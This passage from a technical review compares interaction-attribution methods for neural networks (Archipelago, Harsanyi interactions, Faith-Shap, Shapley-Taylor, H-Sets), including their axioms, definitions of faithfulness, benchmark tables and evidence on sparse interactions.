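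Tsang and colleagues also tested ArchDetect on four artificial functions of 40 inputs. It ranked the true pairs perfectly on all four, while the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor did so on one and were close to chance on the rest. Tsang and colleagues say that the other two methods were not designed for these contexts. But the exact indices would have found the pairs. In a function with a 20-way effect of 2, the Shapley interaction index is 2/19 for each pair inside the effect and zero for unrelated pairs. Nobody can compute all the masked outputs for 40 inputs, so the failures probably come from estimating the indices by sampling.

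### Is ArchAttribute an interaction index?

ArchAttribute fails the dummy and efficiency axioms that Tsai and colleagues set for interaction indices. If the running example had a fourth input that never changes the output, the set {1, 4} would still score 1, not 0. With a maximum size of 2, the ArchAttribute scores add up to 5, not 6.

The first failure does little harm when the two parts of Archipelago work together. An input that never changes the output has a discrete derivative of zero with every other input, so ArchDetect doesn't group it with any of them and ArchAttribute gives it zero. The efficiency problem is more serious. Tsang and colleagues prove that the scores of disjoint groups add up correctly if the model is a sum of separate functions, one for each group. That condition can fail when an analyst drops weaker pairs, as it did with {1, 2} and {3}.

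Tsang and colleagues add their own axiom, Set Attribution, which requires that if a model is a sum of functions of separate groups of inputs, each group gets the value of its function. For x₁·x₂ + x₃, the pair {1, 2} should get x₁·x₂. They show that the Shapley interaction index, Shapley-Taylor and Integrated Hessians violate the axiom. Part of their argument is wrong, because they say that Integrated Hessians always gives zero to an input without interactions, which overlooks the first derivative in the self-term. They acknowledge that Integrated Gradients can satisfy the axiom if its scores are summed within each group. Harsanyi interactions also satisfy it when summed within each group, and the sum is then the ArchAttribute score.

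To test interpretability, Tsang and colleagues compared the highest and lowest 10% of each method's scores with human labels. They used BERT with sentiment labels for phrases, and ResNet152 with labels for image segments. For the segments they report the AUC, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

| Method | Correlation with phrase labels | Segment AUC |
|---|---|---|
| ArchAttribute | 0.836 | 0.919 |
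| Integrated Gradients | 0.737 | 0.786 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0.286 | 0.626 |
| Integrated Hessians | 0.128 | not tested |
| Shapley interaction index | −0.018 | 0.530 |

The human labels describe the sentiment of a whole phrase, which is what ArchAttribute measures. The three interaction indices measure what a combination adds beyond its parts, and Tsang and colleagues could run them only on pairs. The results are good evidence that people should use a group's total effect to find out which way a phrase moves the model's output, but they don't show which method finds better interactions.

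### Taylor interactions

Zhang's group has its own way of relating derivative-based methods to masking-based ones. In *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2023) start from the Taylor expansion of the network around the baseline, a sum of terms such as (x₁ − b₁)²·(x₂ − b₂), each with a coefficient. Masking either input makes this term zero. Deng and colleagues prove that all the terms involving exactly the inputs in S add up to the Harsanyi interaction of S.

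They then rewrite fourteen attribution methods as rules for assigning these terms to individual inputs. The Shapley value splits each term equally among its inputs, while Integrated Gradients divides it in proportion to the exponents, so for x₁²·x₂·x₃² the shares are 2/5, 1/5 and 2/5. Occlusion-1, which masks one input and records the drop in output, gives the whole term to each of its inputs and so counts it several times. Deng and colleagues consider an allocation fair if it covers nearly all terms, gives nothing to uninvolved inputs and distributes each effect exactly once. Six of the fourteen methods meet all three conditions.

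The rewriting is less convincing for Gradient × Input, which multiplies each input by the output's derivative. Deng and colleagues equate its score with a first-order Taylor term, but that term uses the derivative at the baseline, while Gradient × Input uses the derivative at the input. In the running example, the first-order terms are 1, 0 and 0, while Gradient × Input gives 6, 5 and 3, the same as Occlusion-1.

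All fourteen methods score single inputs, and they don't include Integrated Hessians or Archipelago, but the approach extends to both. Applying the rule for Integrated Gradients twice gives the ordered pair (i, j) a share of κᵢ·κⱼ/K² of each term, where κᵢ and κⱼ are the exponents of the two inputs and K is the sum of all exponents. ArchAttribute counts every term whose inputs all lie inside the group. The most similar of the fourteen methods is Occlusion-patch, which masks a patch of an image and therefore counts every term that involves at least one input in the patch. Tsang and colleagues also tested this score, which they called Difference, and it did worse than ArchAttribute, with a phrase correlation of 0.639 and a segment AUC of 0.705.

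In *Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition*, Gevaert and Saeys (2024) prove that attribution methods based on removing inputs, whether they score single inputs or groups, are values or interaction indices of a cooperative game. This result covers ArchAttribute, which compares two masked outputs, but not Integrated Hessians, which needs derivatives.

### H-Sets on image classifiers

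In April 2026, Mehrotra, Clifford and colleagues combined elements of both approaches in *H-Sets*, which uses second derivatives to detect interacting pixels and then scores whole sets. In each segment of an image, H-Sets starts from the pixel with the highest Integrated Gradients score, adds pixels that have a large second derivative with it, and continues from those. They call a set's score a Harsanyi dividend, but their formula adds up nonnegative scores of randomly chosen subsets without the alternating signs, so it is not the Harsanyi interaction.

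Mehrotra and colleagues compared H-Sets with Archipelago and other methods on four networks and two image collections, ImageNet and a set of bird photographs. The main test, ROAD, removes the highest-scoring pixels step by step and measures how much the prediction worsens, so higher ROAD scores are better.

| Method | ROAD, ImageNet | ROAD, birds | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| H-Sets | 0.26–0.38 | 0.60–0.65 | 16–46 |
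| Archipelago | 0.21–0.32 | 0.06–0.55 | 6–14 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.06–0.30 | 0.56–0.61 | under 0.3 |

H-Sets beat both methods on every network, but on the bird photographs its lead over Integrated Gradients was small. In an additional test, DeepLIFT, which scores only single inputs, did better than H-Sets on two of the four ImageNet networks (0.431 against 0.34 and 0.425 against 0.38). When Mehrotra and colleagues chose the starting pixels at random, H-Sets' scores on the bird photographs fell to 0.49–0.57, below Integrated Gradients on three of the four networks. Much of H-Sets' advantage may therefore come from the single-pixel scores used to start the search.

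The H-Sets paper also claims that its method consistently does best on a second measure, the correlation between a method's scores and the changes in output after masking random pixels. But in the paper's results, Archipelago does better on one of the networks for both image collections, and most differences are smaller than the spread between runs. The paper does not test Integrated Hessians, which it says takes a lot of computation, or any of the lab's three indices.

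## What does each side mean by "faithful", and what have the tests shown?

Ren et al. and Tsai et al. both call an explanation faithful if its effects add up to the model's masked outputs. They predict v(S), the model's output when only the features in S are left unmasked, by adding the effects of all subsets of S. Ren et al. require an exact match for every S and allow subsets of any size, while Tsai et al. limit the size of the subsets and look for the closest match.

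### Exact reconstruction holds for any function

Ren and colleagues prove that the Harsanyi interactions within S add up to v(S) for each of the 2ⁿ masked inputs, and that no other list of effects does. The list is unique because the effect of the empty set must equal v(∅), which then determines the effect of each single input variable, then of each pair, and so on.

This proof doesn't require v to come from a neural network. Tsai and colleagues state the same identity in their preliminaries as a property of every set function, and Gevaert and Saeys recall it as the inclusion-exclusion principle. A list of 2ⁿ random numbers would also pass the test. Exact reconstruction is therefore no evidence about what a network has learned, and it doesn't support Ren and colleagues' conclusion that the interactions encode "the same logic" as the network. It also gives no reason to prefer one baseline,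 since the reconstruction is exact for every baseline. The interactions are unique only if AND effects alone are allowed, because many different AND-OR lists reconstruct the same outputs.

Sparsity can hold for one network and fail for another. Ren and colleagues report that 10 to 100 interactions are enough to approximate the output of most networks they tried. To reduce the number of interactions, they repeatedly delete the one whose removal leaves the smallest squared error, without changing the values of the rest. Refitting those values would improve the approximation, but they argue that the refitted values would lose their game-theoretic meaning.

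### Faithfulness as a best fit

Tsai and colleagues do refit. For a maximum size ℓ, they choose the effects E(T) that minimise

Σ μ(S) · (v(S) − Σ E(T))²,

where the outer sum runs over all S and the inner sum over all T inside S with at most ℓ members. The weight μ(S) is proportional to (n − 1) / (C(n, |S|) · |S| · (n − |S|)), so very small and very large sets count most. For the empty and the full set the weight is infinite, which forces an exact match there and gives efficiency. Tsai and colleagues prove that Faith-Shap is the only index of this regression type that satisfies linearity, symmetry, dummy and efficiency. Equal weights for all sets give a different index, Faith-Banzhaf, which gives up efficiency.

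The two standards rank the indices differently on the running example. The table gives the mean squared error over all eight masked outputs.

| Explanation | Effects allowed | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi, all sizes | 7 | 0 |
| Faith-Banzhaf, ℓ = 2 | 6 and a constant | 0.14 |
| Faith-Shap, ℓ = 2 | 6 | 0.19 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 6 | 0.38 |
| Harsanyi, single inputs and pairs only | 6 | 1.13 |
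| Shapley value | 3 | 3.88 |
| Shapley interaction | 7 | 21.25 |

Faith-Shap is off by 0.5 on six of the eight outputs. The truncated Harsanyi list gets seven right but is off by 3 on the output for the full input, which is usually the prediction someone wants explained. However, only three of the seven Harsanyi interactions are nonzero, and those three reproduce all eight outputs. The lab's approach works well when a model has few interactions, even if some of them involve many inputs, while Faith-Shap works well when small sets can approximate the model, even if an exact description of the model is very long.

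### Ren and colleagues' comparison

Ren and colleagues ran two tests against the older indices. The first used functions with known patterns, such as x₁x₃ + x₃x₄x₅ + x₄x₆, which has three of them. For a function with m patterns, they took each method's m strongest interactions and divided the number that matched true patterns by the number of distinct sets across the method's list and the list of true patterns. For the second test, they trained two small networks on functions built from AND and OR rules. MLP-5 has five layers, and ResMLP-5 adds skip connections.

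| Test | Harsanyi | Shapley interaction | Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Add-Mul functions | 1.00 | 0.61 | 0.27 | 0.55 |
| Second set of functions | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| And-Or rules, MLP-5 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.35 | 0.69 |
| And-Or rules, ResMLP-5 | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.35 | 0.69 |

For functions like the one above, the Harsanyi interactions were certain to score perfectly, because the known patterns are products of inputs and the Harsanyi interactions are the coefficients of those products. Shapley-Taylor with k = 2 cannot report {3, 4, 5}, so it can score at most 0.5 on that function. The trained networks are a better test, because a network may not learn its target function exactly. On those networks, the Shapley interaction index came fairly close, with a score of 0.87, which corresponds to finding roughly 93% of the patterns.

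The other test measured the mean squared reconstruction error over masked inputs, on networks trained on three standard tables of data. These are the results for ResMLP-5:

| Method | TV news | Census | Bike sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsanyi | 1.1 × 10⁻¹¹ | 8.5 × 10⁻¹² | 1.9 × 10⁻⁹ |
| Shapley value | 130.8 | 51.4 | 7,954 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 2 | 236.0 | 38.8 | 5,220 |
| Shapley-Taylor, k = 3 | 252.4 | 60.5 | 5,046 |
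| Shapley interaction | 5,599 | 2,719 | 120,000 |

On MLP-5, Shapley-Taylor with k = 2 had an error of 182.0 on the TV news data. The Harsanyi errors are zero apart from rounding, as they would be for any function. The comparison is unfair to the other methods. Shapley values and Shapley-Taylor use far fewer effects, and the Shapley interaction index was not designed to be summed over sets of all sizes. Ren and colleagues cite Faith-Shap but did not run it. Faith-Banzhaf would have been an even closer comparison, because it minimises this unweighted error for a given maximum size.

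In the table, Shapley-Taylor fits the TV news data worse than plain Shapley values do, and raising k from 2 to 3 makes the fit worse on two of the three datasets. These results support Tsai and colleagues' complaint that Shapley-Taylor gives up accuracy on the sets in between to match the smallest sets and the full input.

A fairer test of the lab's method would measure the error of its shortened lists. Ren and colleagues instead score those lists by comparing the strength of the retained interactions with the gap that remains on the full input. Omitted positive and negative effects can cancel in that gap, so a list could score well and still predict partly masked inputs badly. The choice of metric matters in this field generally. Gevaert and Saeys point to studies in which the explanation rated best depends on the quality metric used.

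### Tsai and colleagues' team of eleven

Tsai and colleagues argue for Faith-Shap using the team of 11 people described earlier, with a friction loss of 0.1 per pair instead of 0.2. Faith-Shap gives each person 0.95 and each pair −0.091. Shapley-Taylor gives each person 0 and each pair 0.1, so friction appears as cooperation. A team of five produces 4.0. Faith-Shap predicts about 3.9 for that team, and Shapley-Taylor predicts 1.0. Faith-Shap's one large error is for a person working alone, for whom it predicts 0.95 instead of 0.

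The Harsanyi interactions reproduce every team's output, but they need all 2,036 sets of two or more people to do so, as they did with the larger loss. By direct calculation, the only difference from that case is that the interaction for pairs rises from 1.8 to 1.9. Larger groups have stronger interactions, so leaving them out causes large errors. Single people and pairs alone would predict an output of 104.5 for the full team, which actually produces 5.5. The interactions may therefore not be sparse, even for a simple function.

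The example puts Harsanyi interactions and Shapley-Taylor at a disadvantage because its only irregularity concerns people working alone, and both methods take their scores for single people from those cases. Tsai and colleagues' second example, a family that builds wind turbines, has the same kind of irregularity, because one member acting alone can use a turbine that the family already owns. Neither example shows how often trained networks behave this way.

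On trained models, Tsai and colleagues mainly measured how many model calls it takes to estimate each index accurately. With the language model BERT and 15-word film reviews, Faith-Shap needed 887 calls, Shapley-Taylor 2,781 and the Shapley interaction index 3,960. Needing fewer calls is a practical advantage, but it doesn't show that an index matches the model more closely. Their examples from the reviews are plausible. In "I have Never forgot this movie", "Never" and "forgot" each have a negative score, but their joint effect is 0.818.

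### How sparse are trained networks?

Li and Zhang provide the broadest evidence for sparsity, from small networks trained on tables, images and three-dimensional shapes. They call an interaction salient if it exceeds 5% of the strongest one, and they found about 20 to 80 salient interactions per input. By this standard, all 2,036 interactions in the team example would be salient. The counts are less impressive when the input is divided into few parts. Li and Zhang usually used 8 to 10 annotated parts for images and shapes. Eighty interactions would be nearly a third of the 256 possible sets for 8 parts, but only 8% of the 1,024 for 10. The counts also depend on the baseline, which Ren and colleagues confirmed by tuning it for MLP-5 on 20 TV news samples.

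Li and Zhang tested whether the same interactions recur, to find out whether they are more than a mathematical transformation. Within a category, a list of 30 to 100 frequent interactions covered more than 60–80% of the salient ones. Between two networks trained for the same task, 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in the other, and the strongest interactions overlapped most. For randomly chosen sets, the figure was usually below 5%. An interaction also tended to push the network's output in the same direction for different inputs of a category. The average agreement was above 80%, where the minimum possible is 50%.

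The comparison with random sets probably makes the method look better than it is. Most random subsets of 10 inputs have four to six members. If salient interactions mostly involve fewer inputs, two networks would share more of them than random sets would, even if the networks had learned different things. Ren and colleagues also found much weaker agreement when they compared the strengths of all interactions, not just the salient ones. For pairs of MLP-5 networks that differed only in their starting weights, the similarity was 0.25 to 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1. Training on adversarially altered inputs raised it to between 0.47 and 0.63.

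Li and Zhang's failure cases are more convincing. In one experiment they gave some training examples random labels, and in another they added noise to the inputs. In both cases the interactions recurred less often across inputs and agreed less in direction. The reconstruction stayed exact, as the identity guarantees, so recurrence measures something about the network that the identity does not. But Li and Zhang write that it is "still hard to say" that these interactions are an essential explanation of a network.

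### When should interactions be sparse?

Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, derive sparsity from three conditions, with all outputs measured relative to the baseline output:

- No set of more than M inputs has an interaction.
- The average output never falls as the number of unmasked inputs rises.
- With m′ inputs unmasked, the average output is at least (m′/m)^p times the average with any larger number m unmasked, for some constant p.

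The third condition keeps the full output below n^p times the average output when only one input is unmasked. Together with the other conditions, this limits the total effect A of all interactions of a given size. If a share η of their combined strength remains after positive and negative effects cancel, their absolute values add up to |A|/|η|. At most |A|/(|η|·τ) of them can therefore be stronger than a threshold τ.

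The weak point is η, because the three conditions allow positive and negative effects to cancel almost completely, which can make the limit very large, as Ren, Gao and colleagues acknowledge. They defend the first condition partly by saying that work such as Shapley-Taylor and Faith-Shap commonly ignores interactions among very large sets of features. But those two indices redistribute the effects of large sets instead of ignoring them.

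Ren, Gao and colleagues then counted interactions in three language models on 1,000 sentences. They chose 10 words from each sentence as inputs, which gives 1,024 possible sets of words per sentence.

| Model | Average number of salient interactions | Average upper limit from the proof | Sentences that meet the second condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT-1.3B | 29 | 198 | 90% |
| LLaMA-7B | 51 | 293 | 85% |
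| Aquila-7B | 30 | 184 | 87% |

These counts are low, only 3% to 5% of all sets. The proof explains only part of this, since even sentences that violate the second condition averaged 43 to 80 salient interactions, more than the others but still under 8% of the possible sets. The first condition hardly restricts anything here, because Ren, Gao and colleagues set M to 9, which excludes only the set of all 10 words. The models date from 2022 and 2023 and are small by the standards of 2026. Results for 10 words also do not show how the count grows with longer texts.

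Ren, Gao and colleagues also list cases where sparsity fails. One is a task that depends on whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even. Another is a task with redundant inputs. If any one of 10 blue patches is enough to recognise the sky, the rule produces 1,023 nonzero Harsanyi interactions instead of one OR interaction. Random noise in the output is also a problem, because the interaction of a set S adds up 2^|S| masked outputs with alternating signs. If the noise is independent across outputs, the interaction of a set of 10 inputs has about 1,000 times the noise variance of a single output.

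Researchers outside these two groups are also interested in sparsity. In their 2026 paper on H-Sets, Mehrotra and colleagues cite methods that recover a sparse Möbius transform as related work, and note that these methods depend on assumptions, for example that interactions involve few inputs.

### Who cites and tests whom

The lab's papers cite work on the other indices more than that work cites the lab. Ren and colleagues and Li and Zhang both cite Roubens and Grabisch's index, Shapley-Taylor, Faith-Shap and Integrated Hessians, but not Archipelago. Ren, Gao and colleagues cite the first three but neither Integrated Hessians nor Archipelago. The 54 references in Tsai and colleagues' paper include Integrated Hessians and Archipelago but none of the lab's papers, although Tsai and colleagues write Faith-Shap's closed form in terms of the quantity that the lab calls the Harsanyi interaction.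 Mehrotra and colleagues discuss Faith-Shap, Shapley-Taylor, Integrated Hessians and Archipelago.

Papers that cite an index have rarely tested it. Ren and colleagues ran the Shapley interaction index and Shapley-Taylor. Tsai and colleagues compared Faith-Shap with those two and, for some text examples, with Integrated Hessians and Archipelago. Neither group compared a short list of Harsanyi interactions with a Faith-Shap explanation of the same length on the same trained network.
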